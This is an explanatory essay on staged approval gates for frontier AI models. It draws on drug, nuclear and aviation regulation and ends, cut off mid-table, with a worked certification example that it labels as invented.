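# Staged approval gates for frontier AI and the objections that must be closed at each

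## What an approval gate is and how a frontier model is made

An approval gate is a point between two phases of a project where a firm needs permission to continue, usually from a government regulator. Governments use such gates for new drugs, nuclear plants and aircraft. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies have proposed them for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. These gates are part of a wider arrangement called approval regulation, in which a firm may not proceed, for example to sell a product, until a regulator has accepted evidence of its safety.

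An approval gate works like a wiring inspection in a new house. In many towns, an inspector has to check the wiring before anyone covers the walls, because nobody can check it afterward without tearing them open. The inspection is the gate, and the builder who wants to pass it is the applicant. If the inspector finds a loose cable and writes it down, the note is a formal objection, a recorded statement of a shortfall that the applicant must answer before the gate opens. After the electrician secures the cable, the inspector looks again and signs, and that recorded decision is the closure of the objection. An order to stop work in the meantime is a hold. The inspector might instead let the builder cover the bedrooms while the kitchen wall stays open. This is a conditional approval, which lets the applicant proceed while some objections stay open, with limits or deadlines attached.

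Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to some or all of its next activities. These two powers reinforce each other. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A firm that expects to bring more products to the same regulator also has a reason to stay in good standing. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost to the experiments before the decision and little to the decision itself.

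### Rules that work without a gate

Under much regulation, firms must provide safety information but decide for themselves whether to proceed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on the government's view of those results. The European Union's AI Act is closer to an approval gate because it requires certain high-risk systems to be assessed against standards before they go into use. Carpenter and Ezell still distinguish this from a regulator's veto based on experiments.

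Liability law, by contrast, lets a court make a company pay after someone has been harmed. It influences the company's earlier decisions only as far as the company fears having to pay.

Voluntary testing can be extensive and still leave the release decision entirely to the developer. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving its model GPT-4 before release, with outside experts probing it for dangerous outputs. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what result would be bad enough to delay the launch.

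### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the law of 1938

In 1937, American drug makers had to follow labeling rules but could choose which tests to run. That June, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors already used safely as a tablet and powder against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally found in antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity before the company sent out 633 shipments. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

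Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If Massengill had called it a "solution," the agency would have had no charge to bring. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all of the 240 gallons except about 6 that patients had drunk.

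The case is an unusually clear argument for gates. According to Ballentine, a few simple animal experiments would have exposed the danger, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. Gates work best when a cheap, well-understood test will find the fault.

A bill to replace the old law had sat in Congress for five years, according to the agency's own history, FDA's *Part II*. After the deaths it passed, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. In section 505 the U.S. Congress (1938) barred anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an effective application, which had to include full reports of the safety investigations. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then housed the FDA, could refuse on four grounds:

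- The tests left out methods that were reasonably applicable.
- The results showed that the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing controls could not preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
- The Secretary had too little information to decide.

The second half of the second ground and the fourth ground matter most because they let the government refuse a drug over a gap in the applicant's evidence, without proving that the drug was dangerous. The applicant had a right to notice and a hearing before a refusal, and could appeal to a federal court afterwards. If the facts later supported the drug, the Secretary had to revoke the refusal, which is an early form of closure.

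Under the 1938 act, a drug application took effect by default on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary refused it or postponed it, to the 180th day at the latest. If the Secretary did nothing, the drug could be sold, an arrangement known as deemed approval. Congress has since reversed this default, and the present text of *P.L. 75–717* (1938) forbids sale without "an approval of an application." The 1938 act also required the Secretary to exempt drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts, so its gate applied to sale and not to research. Much of the argument over frontier models is about whether a gate at the point of sale comes too late.

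### From plan to release

In the planning stage, a developer's engineers choose the model's design, its training data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training will use. They can also estimate the model's performance in advance with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to compute and data.

Pretraining comes next. The model works through an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to improve these predictions. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American approval regime, notes that the weights amount to a single computer file.

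In post-training the developer turns this broad predictor into a useful system. People rate its answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good responses or for solving problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of training compute, but that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. A regulator who examined only the pretraining plan would miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

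Throughout training, the developer saves intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. Engineers return to a checkpoint when a run fails, and they can also test checkpoints to see what the unfinished model can do.

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. Their staff may use it for programming or AI research, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a company using a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The developer may then release the model through a chatbot or programming interface, which keeps the weights on its own computers, or release the weights openly for anyone to download. After release, customers and other developers may change the model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools.

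A gate could stand at any of these points.

| Position of the gate | What the applicant could show by then | What could already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Design, planned compute, predicted abilities, security of the data center | Theft of research secrets; no model exists yet |
| At a checkpoint | Tests of the unfinished model | Abilities that nobody predicted; theft of a saved copy |
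| Before internal use | Tests of the trained model | Theft of the weights; harmful behavior during testing |
| Before release | Fuller tests, outside review, experience from internal use | Damage through internal use, including a flawed model helping to build its successor |
| Before a major change after release | Records of real use and incidents | Misuse by customers; copies of open weights beyond recall |

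Moving the gate later improves the evidence but lengthens the period in which harm can happen without any review. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they arise, will probably arise during training, when they are also hardest to detect. Whether a model will have certain abilities may not be settled until training ends. At the first gate there is no model to examine, so a reviewer has to judge a forecast and a set of precautions.

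### Why a regulator would want the evidence first

The developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside. Carpenter and Ezell write that companies hesitate to share information about proprietary models, document them inconsistently, and may never write up some internal testing. *Certified Safe* argues that a gate changes the incentive, because a company that wants permission has to make its case with data. This argument alone supports disclosure, but justifying a veto also requires the claim that some harms are too large or too permanent to deal with afterwards.

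Theft of a model's weights is the clearest candidate for a harm that could occur before release. A drug that fails in development sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, and few people would gain by stealing it. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it, and *Certified Safe* cites RAND research that found current security inadequate against the best-resourced attackers. The theft could happen months before any release, and a regulator could not retrieve the stolen file the way the FDA could track down bottles of a drug in drugstores. This reasoning supports an early gate with security requirements much more than it supports a gate only at release.

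There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with drugs. Drug reviewers mostly know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials let them estimate how often those harms occur. Carpenter and Ezell warn that frontier models may cause harms nobody has yet imagined, to which nobody can assign a probability. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a drug already on sale does not usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later, while a widely used AI system needs continuous monitoring and can go wrong because of a failure elsewhere in the company. They would rather regulate the large developer as a whole, much as governments supervise banks. Neither objection resolves the theft problem, but both cast doubt on how much safety approving a single model can provide.

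### How licensing entered AI policy

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, asked the Senate for a licensing regime in April 2023. The idea drew wide attention on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, Altman called for a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. In his written testimony, which was more guarded, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for both development and release. Licensing would let the government block a model, whereas registration would only inform it that the model exists. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University,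 called at the same hearing for an FDA-like regime covering large-scale deployment.

Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed licenses for the deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. Its 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave three reasons for treating these models differently: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models can spread quickly. They also warned against stifling innovation and against moving too slowly.

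In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which the policy database AGORA reproduces. It called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses. A company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework covered legal liability and transparency separately, as additions to licensing. Read strictly, it based the license on a company's procedures. It did not specify a stage at which the company would have to wait for a decision on a particular model. Congress did not enact the framework, and more detailed proposals followed in 2025 and 2026.

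The 2023 proposals left most of the practical design open. Something has to trigger the gate, and a capability threshold is awkward before training, when there is no capability to measure. Someone who knows enough to object well must have the right to do so. The applicant needs to know what evidence will close an objection, or the reviewer can keep asking for more. The reviewer needs a deadline, with a rule for what happens if it is missed. In 1938 Congress chose to let the drug go on sale in that case, but an AI law could just as easily hold the model back. Lawmakers also have to decide who pays for the tests and who bears the losses from delay, including delay to useful products.

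## How drug and nuclear regulators raise and close objections

American drug law settles many of the practical questions that the 2023 AI proposals left open, and it applies well before a product goes on sale. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress extended the FDA's power to trials on people, which the 1938 act had left out. A company or university must now file an investigational new drug application (IND) before testing an unapproved drug on humans. The FDA can respond with a clinical hold, an order that delays a planned trial or suspends a running one.

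### The clinical hold

Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a hold or clears the trial sooner. Before it takes effect, nobody may give the drug to a volunteer. This gate therefore works by deemed approval, as the 1938 gate did.

During those 30 days, specialists in manufacturing quality, animal toxicology and clinical medicine read the application. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), a manual for the agency's drug center, requires a reviewer who recommends a hold to record the reason and the information needed to address the deficiency. A team leader signs the review, and files a separate one if they disagree with it. The director of the review division makes the final decision and may not delegate it.

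The director cannot impose a hold for just any reason. For a Phase 1 trial, which usually tests safety and dosage in a small group, the regulations allow five grounds:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run it.
- The brochure that describes the drug to investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
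- The application contains too little information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women with that disease only because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works, usually in larger groups. The FDA may also object to these trials if the plan is clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives. It cannot hold a Phase 1 trial on that ground, so a small, safe study with a weak scientific design can go ahead. The manual also advises reviewers not to raise at this stage shortfalls that would matter only in an application to sell the drug. A regulator of frontier models would need some similar restraint at a gate before training.

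The FDA has broader grounds for stopping studies that lack an adequate control group. It may stop one if the study draws patients away from a better trial, or if the FDA commissioner decides that continuing would not be in the public interest.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of what reviewers object to. The animal studies may not support the proposed dose, or the product's impurities may be too poorly defined to judge the hazard. Another example is a trial plan that gives all the volunteers the drug at the same time instead of staggering the doses, even though the drug has a high potential for unpredictable acute reactions.

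Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the matter with the applicant, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone but must send a written explanation within 30 days. Under the manual, the letter must state the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the applicant must take. Reviewers label comments that do not justify a hold as nonhold issues and put them at the end of the letter or in a separate one. Under the regulations, advice that comes without a hold order is not binding, and the applicant does not have to reply to it. Separating the two protects the applicant from reviewers who would otherwise present their preferences as requirements.

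A full hold stops every trial under the application. A partial hold stops only some of them, or one part of a trial. It can also serve as a conditional approval, letting current trials run but blocking later ones until the applicant fixes the deficiency. When the FDA halts a trial under way, investigators may not enroll anyone new, and patients already in the trial are expected to stop taking the drug unless the agency permits them to continue for their own safety.

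To get a hold lifted, the applicant must submit what the FDA calls a complete response, which addresses in writing every deficiency in the hold letter, even if it does not resolve them all. An applicant might address an objection by arguing, for instance, that an animal study is unnecessary, and the reviewers can then decide whether they accept the argument. Staff have 14 days to tell the applicant if something is missing. The FDA has 30 days from receiving a complete response to lift, modify or keep the hold, and it must give reasons in writing.

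If the FDA misses this second deadline, the hold stays in force, even though a new trial can start when the agency does not respond. The manual describes missed deadlines as rare. When one is missed, staff must tell the applicant how the review is going and record the cause of the delay.

The list of deficiencies may also grow, because the FDA can keep a hold in place over new ones it finds in the applicant's response. Applicants can later get some protection against shifting demands by requesting a meeting at the end of Phase 2. There the two sides can agree on the design of the large final trials, and the FDA records the agreement in minutes. Trials that follow the agreement count as sufficient in objective and design for a marketing application unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise.

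An applicant who disputes a hold can ask for reconsideration, but only within the FDA. The applicant can take procedural complaints to an ombudsman. In a scientific dispute, the applicant can request a meeting with the reviewers and their managers and propose outside experts, whom the FDA may invite. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five inactive years the FDA may terminate it.

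### How often holds happen

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug center received 1,410 first-time INDs and placed 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within the first 30 days. Within a year, 64 of the 125 had come off hold, after a median of 111 days and a range of 32 to 341. The median leaves out applications that were still on hold or that sponsors had withdrawn, so it understates how long a typical hold lasts. Even so, more than 95 percent of first-time applications were active within a year.

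Of those 125 holds, 67 cited clinical problems, 60 manufacturing quality and 39 animal toxicology, with some citing more than one. Most were about gaps in the application. The most common manufacturing fault was a missing certificate of analysis, the document that reports the test results for a batch. Of the 67 holds with clinical problems, only 5 involved a known danger that the trial plan did not address. The rest involved missing safeguards, such as rules for when to stop giving a patient the drug. Applicants can often fill such gaps without new research, which helps explain why half the holds ended within the year.

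Of 39 holds on running cancer drug trials that companies disclosed between 2016 and 2021, 29 were about toxicity and took a median of 74 days to resolve. The seven manufacturing holds took a median of 108 days. These figures cover only public holds, because the FDA keeps its reviews confidential. Companies often announce a hold because securities rules require them to tell investors.

The frequency of clinical holds also changes over time. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, a 2023 trade-press article, reported that holds on drugs had reached a 12-year high while holds on gene and cell therapies had fallen by 52.3 percent from their peak. In March 2023, the leaders of a House health subcommittee complained to the FDA that it was imposing holds on some of these therapies for issues that a discussion might have settled. Inside Health Policy reported on a study in which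 current and former FDA officials, assessing their own agency's work, credited a pilot program in 2023 and 2024 with reducing holds on gene therapies.

Holds may also burden applicants who never receive one. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, then acting head of the agency's biologics center, writes that companies routinely submit too much data because they fear a hold and cannot tell from the guidance what a Phase 1 trial requires. Hold rates don't measure that extra work. In September, FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The agency hopes to settle problems before the 30-day review begins, so that some can be resolved in conversation, earlier and with less effort, instead of becoming formal objections.

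### Major objections in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) raises its main objections later, when a company has finished its trials and applies to sell a drug across the European Union. Its Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, made up of experts from the member states, has up to 210 days of working time to assess the drug's quality, safety and efficacy. The European Commission then makes the legal decision, nearly always in line with the committee's opinion.

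By day 120, the committee sends the applicant a list of questions and stops the clock. The list separates major objections from "other concerns." The EMA's assessment report template defines major objections as deficiencies that preclude a recommendation to authorize the drug. The applicant must also answer the other concerns satisfactorily, so they are less optional than the FDA's nonhold comments.

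The template also provides for trade secrets. A drug company often buys its active ingredient from a manufacturer that will not show it the full process. If the reviewers find a fault in the confidential part of the manufacturer's file, they put it in an appendix that the applicant does not receive and send the objection to the manufacturer in confidence, so the applicant can be waiting on an answer it is not allowed to read.

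According to an EMA workshop report, the applicant has three months to answer the list of questions, and the committee may grant up to three more if the applicant requests and justifies them. In guidance on response times, EMA tells applicants that their answers should generally not introduce substantial data from new studies unless the committee asked for them. Answers may include new analyses, such as follow-up results from a study already in the file. An applicant who can answer a major objection only by running another trial will therefore struggle to close it within the same review.

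After the clock restarts, the committee assesses the answers and usually sends a second, shorter list, which EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* calls the list of outstanding issues. The clock stops again, generally for up to a month. If major objections remain, the applicant usually explains its case to the committee in person. Either side can request this hearing.

A major objection that is still open at the end prevents a favorable opinion. Many companies withdraw at this point because they can reapply with better data and no formal refusal on record. A company that receives a negative opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination, which a different pair of committee members leads. For a drug that meets an urgent need, the committee may also recommend conditional approval, which requires the company to supply the missing data later. The committee must first judge that the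 benefit of having the drug now outweighs the risk from the missing data.

Stopping the clock while applicants answer questions makes it clear who is responsible for the delay. In 2022, applicants spent more time on average on their answers than the European Medicines Agency (EMA) spent on assessment, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The EMA became stricter about extensions. Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* reports that no company withdrew after being refused an extension and that the companies answered within the agreed time. This early evidence suggests that applicants had been asking for more time than they needed.

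Novel products take longer. *Impact of regulatory measures on the approval timelines*, a study of gene, cell and tissue therapies at the EMA, found that the review clock was stopped for a median of 164 days in total, with a range of 26 to 1,351. More than half of the products went through several rounds. Products in PRIME, a scheme that gives promising medicines early support, had a median first stop of 58 days, against 169 for the others. The agency chooses which products enter PRIME, so part of the gap may reflect stronger candidates. The gap is still large enough to suggest that early contact between reviewers and applicants is worthwhile, especially for a technology reviewers have seldom seen.

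### The reactor assessment in Britain

Reactor regulators have a problem closer to that of a large training run, because a design fault is very expensive to correct once the builder has poured the concrete. Britain addresses this with the Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has permission to build it on a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) covers safety and security, and the Environment Agency covers waste and discharges, together with its Welsh counterpart if the reactor might be built in Wales.

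The assessment is voluntary. The legal gate comes later, when the company that will run the plant needs a site license and then ONR's consent for the main stages of construction. A vendor goes through the assessment because a customer would otherwise risk ordering a design that fails at the legal gate.

The process now has three steps. In the first, the vendor and the regulators agree on the scope and timetable. In the second, the regulators look for fundamental faults that could rule out the design in Britain. In the third, specialists examine in detail the vendor's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The first round of assessments, which began in 2007, had four steps. After a preparatory step, the regulators looked at the vendor's claims, then the arguments for those claims, then the evidence. This order let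 them find a weak argument before the vendor had spent years gathering data to support it.

ONR grades its questions and objections by seriousness:

- **Regulatory query:** a request for clarification or more information, which does not imply that anything is wrong. The first round used the name "technical query."
- **Regulatory observation:** a potential shortfall that the vendor must do new work to resolve.
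- **Regulatory issue:** a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design.

The vendor writes a resolution plan with actions and dates for each observation or issue, and the regulators now publish the plan along with the objection. Reviewers can ask hundreds of queries without alarming anyone, because a query isn't an accusation. The vendor's managers can also use the grades to decide where to send their engineers first.

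If the regulators are satisfied at the end of the assessment, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a statement of design acceptability. They may still list assessment findings, which are matters that depend on the site or the detailed design and that the future operator has to resolve during construction and commissioning. In the first round, the regulators could also issue an interim acceptance with a list of "GDA issues" (short for Generic Design Assessment). These were significant shortfalls that the vendor had to close before ONR would permit safety-related construction of the reactor buildings.

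### The interim acceptances of 2011

Four vendors entered designs in 2007, and two dropped out the next year. The remaining designs were the EPR, from the French companies EDF and Areva, and the AP1000, from the American company Westinghouse, then owned by Toshiba of Japan.

The most public objection to the EPR concerned its control systems. In 2009 the British regulator raised a regulatory issue because the computers that run the reactor day to day and the systems that shut it down in an emergency were not independent enough of each other, so a single failure might have disabled both. The French and Finnish regulators were reviewing the same design, and that November all three published a joint statement asking for improvements. EDF and Areva responded by adding a hard-wired backup that does not depend on computers.

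The regulators had planned to finish by mid-2011, but after the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March, they waited for a review of the lessons for Britain. On 14 December 2011 they gave both designs interim acceptance, with 31 GDA issues still open for the EPR and 51 for the AP1000. Each issue had a number and a resolution plan that the regulators considered credible. Both lists included the vendor's response to Fukushima. The EPR list also included the detailed design of the new hard-wired backup. The regulators had accepted the principle, but the vendors still had to show that the equipment would work. One of the AP1000 issues concerned valves that a small explosive charge opens to let cooling water into the reactor.

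EDF had a site at Hinkley Point in Somerset and a strong reason to keep going. It and Areva closed all 31 issues in a year, and the EPR received its final acceptance on 13 December 2012. Hinkley Point had received its site license a few weeks earlier. EDF did not commit to building until 2016, largely because of negotiations over financing and the price of the electricity. ONR gave consent for the first reactor's main nuclear buildings in late 2018. EDF once hoped to be generating power by the end of 2017, but it now expects the first reactor to start in about 2030.

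Westinghouse had no British customer in 2011, so it stopped work on its 51 issues. It resumed in 2014, when Toshiba took control of a company that planned to build three AP1000s at Moorside in Cumbria. The regulators gave the design final acceptance on 30 March 2017, more than five years after the interim one. Westinghouse had filed for bankruptcy in the United States the day before, after heavy losses on AP1000 projects there. Toshiba failed to sell the Moorside company and announced in November 2018 that it would wind it up, and nobody has begun building an AP1000 in Britain.

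The interim acceptances worked as conditional approvals should. Customers and investors could see what remained to be done, and EDF could prepare its site and license application while its engineers closed the issues. The open issues still blocked the step that would have been hard to reverse. However, the number of issues was a poor predictor of how each project would fare. How long they took to close depended heavily on whether the vendor had a reason to pay for the work, and neither project's main troubles after acceptance came from the issues on its list.

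The design also kept changing after the issues were closed. In January 2024, Stuart Crooks, who then led the Hinkley Point project for EDF, said that adapting the EPR to British regulations had required 7,000 changes, with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. EDF has an interest in blaming the regulator for its overruns, but his account suggests that meeting British requirements took more than resolving the 31 issues.

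Eight days after the British interim acceptance, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved an amended version of the AP1000. American reviewers check a design largely against detailed rules, while British law requires the operator to show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Westinghouse could therefore fall short in Britain because it had not yet made an argument that American rules did not require. An AI developer that needed approval in several countries could likewise have to demonstrate the same system's safety in several ways.

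### Why the United States added a combined license

American reactor licensing originally had two steps. A utility received a construction permit based on a preliminary design. It applied for an operating license years later, when the design was final and the plant was nearly complete. Opponents could request a hearing at either step. The two steps let engineers finish the design during construction, but the most detailed review came after the utility had spent most of the money.

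The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit for its Shoreham nuclear plant in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its emergency planning requirements for nuclear plants. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part in a plan. The company finished the plant anyway, at a cost of more than $5 billion. The NRC granted a full-power license in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

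In the same month the NRC issued new rules, known as Part 52, that allowed a single combined license for construction and operation. Opponents challenged the rules in court and lost, and Congress wrote the combined license into law in 1992. The applicant now presents an essentially complete design, the site and the emergency plans before construction. The NRC can also certify a standard design in advance, so that each new project does not reopen the same questions. The hearing on these takes place before the builder pours the concrete for the reactor.

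The license also contains the tests that the finished plant must pass, which the NRC calls inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. One might require that a pump deliver a stated flow. The operator reports each item as it is completed during construction, and the NRC must find that the plant has met all the criteria before the operator may load fuel. Opponents can still ask for a hearing near the end of construction, but they have to make an initial showing that the plant has missed or will miss one of the criteria and that safety would suffer. They cannot argue at that hearing that the criteria should have been stricter. To do that, they have to petition the NRC to change the license.

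In exchange for this protection, the applicant must settle much more of the design before construction starts and may need a license amendment to change it later. The two-step route therefore remains available. Kairos Power, which is developing a new type of reactor, used it for a test reactor in Tennessee and received a construction permit in December 2023.

The results have been mixed. In early 2012 the NRC issued combined licenses for two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The owners of Summer abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The Vogtle reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. Unfinished engineering, faulty components and Westinghouse's bankruptcy caused many of these problems. The combined license protected the owners from a second full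 review of a finished plant, but it could do little to prevent such problems.

A gate before pretraining would likewise protect the developer's investment only if the regulator could specify in advance the criteria the finished model must meet. Regulators routinely do this for pumps, but a model's abilities may surprise even its developer. The regulator would therefore have to either leave some criteria open or accept that a model could pass every agreed test and still be dangerous.

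### The parts of a formal objection

The three procedures for raising and closing objections differ most in timing. The FDA must answer quickly, the EMA stops the clock while the applicant prepares its response, and the British regulators follow a timetable they have agreed with the vendor.

| Part | FDA clinical hold | EMA major objection | UK reactor assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The division director, on the reviewers' advice | The committee for human medicines | ONR, and the environment regulators in their own field |
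| Permitted grounds | A list in the regulations, longer for later trials | A deficiency in quality, safety or efficacy that rules out approval | A shortfall in the case for safety, security or environmental protection |
| Severity | Full hold, partial hold or nonhold comment | Major objection or other concern | Query, observation or issue |
| Required answer | A written response to every deficiency in the hold letter | Written answers to every question, normally without new studies | Information for a query; new work under a resolution plan for the higher grades |
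| Who closes it | The division director | The committee | The regulator that raised it |
| Clock | 30 days for the first review and 30 for a complete response; silence never lifts a hold | 210 days of assessment, with stops while the applicant answers | An agreed timetable with no statutory deadline |
| Appeal | Reconsideration within the FDA | Re-examination under different lead members | No statutory appeal; the vendor can take a dispute to the regulator's managers |

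## A complete certification process for one frontier model

The most detailed published plan for certifying a frontier model is *Certified Safe*, which Cole Salvador wrote in 2024 as an undergraduate at Harvard. Salvador based it on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. AI developers work in much the same order as aircraft makers, designing a product, spending heavily on a first version, testing it, and then putting it into service.

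### How the FAA approves an aircraft

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell aircraft of that design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer introduces the project, then agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet and which tests will show that it meets them. The FAA then audits the factory, oversees ground and flight tests, approves the design and, in the last phase, approves mass production. The FAA says certifying a new type can take five to nine years.

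A project's certification basis is the agreed list of requirements that the applicant must show a particular product meets. Most come straight from federal regulations, and they are specific enough to test. For example, a two-engine airliner must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 percent starting at 400 feet above the takeoff surface. Its emergency lights must provide enough light for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing.

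When existing rules don't adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the FAA writes a special condition, an extra requirement for that aircraft. *Certified Safe* reports that the Airbus A380 had 32 of them, including one for the stairs between its decks. The FAA may require only what brings the new feature up to the level of safety that the existing rules intend, and may not use special conditions to raise the standard for ordinary features.

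The FAA publishes each proposed special condition for comment. The A380's condition on sudden gusts (FAA, *Special Conditions*, 2006) took more than five months from proposal to final publication, although the only comment was favorable. In another A380 condition, the FAA replaced the word "control" with "manage" in response to a comment.

The FAA records significant questions and disputes in issue papers. It introduced them because its staff had been handling such matters in conversation and by letter, and many unresolved problems came to light only late in a project. Under FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), a paper goes through four stages:

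1. FAA staff describe the issue and its background.
2. They add the agency's position.
3. The applicant gives its own position, which the FAA usually copies into the paper word for word.
4. The FAA tries to reach agreement and then writes a conclusion.

At each stage, a central office has to sign the paper before the applicant sees it. The office compares it with similar papers from other projects, so that manufacturers with the same problem should get the same answer. When the same paper keeps recurring, the FAA takes this as a sign to issue general guidance.

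The FAA must close every issue paper before it issues the certificate. The FAA's *Issue Paper Process* (2014) tells companies that they can contest a conclusion only with new information or a new proposal. Company employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf may not approve issue papers.

### From aircraft to models

Salvador imagines a new regulator within the Department of Energy, the Federal AI Administration. For each large project, it would set up a board of independent machine learning experts, senior agency officials and any consultants the board asks for. The board would decide whether the applicant may pass each gate.

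*Certified Safe* adopts the certification basis and special conditions but describes no equivalent of the issue paper. This is a gap because, under the plan, the board can object for many reasons but has no standard way to record an objection, the applicant's answer and the outcome.

This example uses invented names, scores and dates to show how the whole process could run with issue papers added. Apart from the issue papers, the rules are Salvador's. A developer called Larkfield plans a model called Heron.

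### Ideation

Larkfield begins with informal talks about Heron's design, its likely abilities and its target release date. Larkfield wants Heron to use websites without human help, so the company and the agency start working out how to test that.

At the gate that ends this phase, the developer only has to report how much training compute it plans to use, including post-training. A model planned for more than 10²⁶ operations enters the full process. When Salvador wrote, no known model had used that much. Smaller projects are otherwise exempt, but the agency could also call in a model just under the threshold or one with an unusual new design. Larkfield reports 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so Heron's certification formally begins.

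The agency has nothing to reject at this gate, because it uses the report only to separate large projects from small ones. The risk is that a developer files a false report, but Salvador thinks such a large training run would be hard to hide because it costs so much and few data centers can handle it.

### Before training

Larkfield may not start training until it has a training authorization. Its application has five parts:

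- Model details: the design, the training data and the planned deployment, such as a public chatbot or a programming interface.
- Training timeline: the exact amount of compute, divided among pretraining and the later stages.
- Checkpoint estimates: the scores that the developer expects the unfinished model to reach at several points in training, with a tolerance range around each.
- Safety measures: the tests and precautions during training, with a margin in case the model turns out somewhat more capable than expected.
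- Site security: the protection of every place that will hold the model, and of the staff credentials and software that give access to it.

The agency would rate data centers by the strongest attacker they could keep out. The more capable the developer expects its model to be, the more secure the data center would have to be.

The board examines the checkpoint estimates most closely. Larkfield has to support them with scaling laws, results from earlier models or other arguments, and if the board cannot verify that these are reasonable, it will probably refuse the application. Salvador expects developers to try to predict accurately, because overestimating means paying for security they don't need and underestimating risks a pause in training.

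The tolerance ranges weaken this incentive, because a developer that sets wide ranges will rarely fall outside them. Salvador accepts wide ranges for very novel models and expects the developer to refine them as training goes on. The board could also base the required security on the top of the range, so that a wide range would cost the developer money.

One of Heron's estimates concerns a set of 200 tasks in which the model tries to break into computer systems. Larkfield predicts that the finished model will solve 38 percent of them, with a range of 30 to 46 percent. The board authorizes training at a data center that is secure enough for a model scoring up to 50 percent.

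### Training

Inspectors check that Larkfield is following the authorization, and Larkfield tests Heron at each checkpoint. At the halfway point, Heron solves far more of the break-in tasks than Larkfield predicted.

| Training compute used | Original prediction and range | Revised prediction and range | Measured score |
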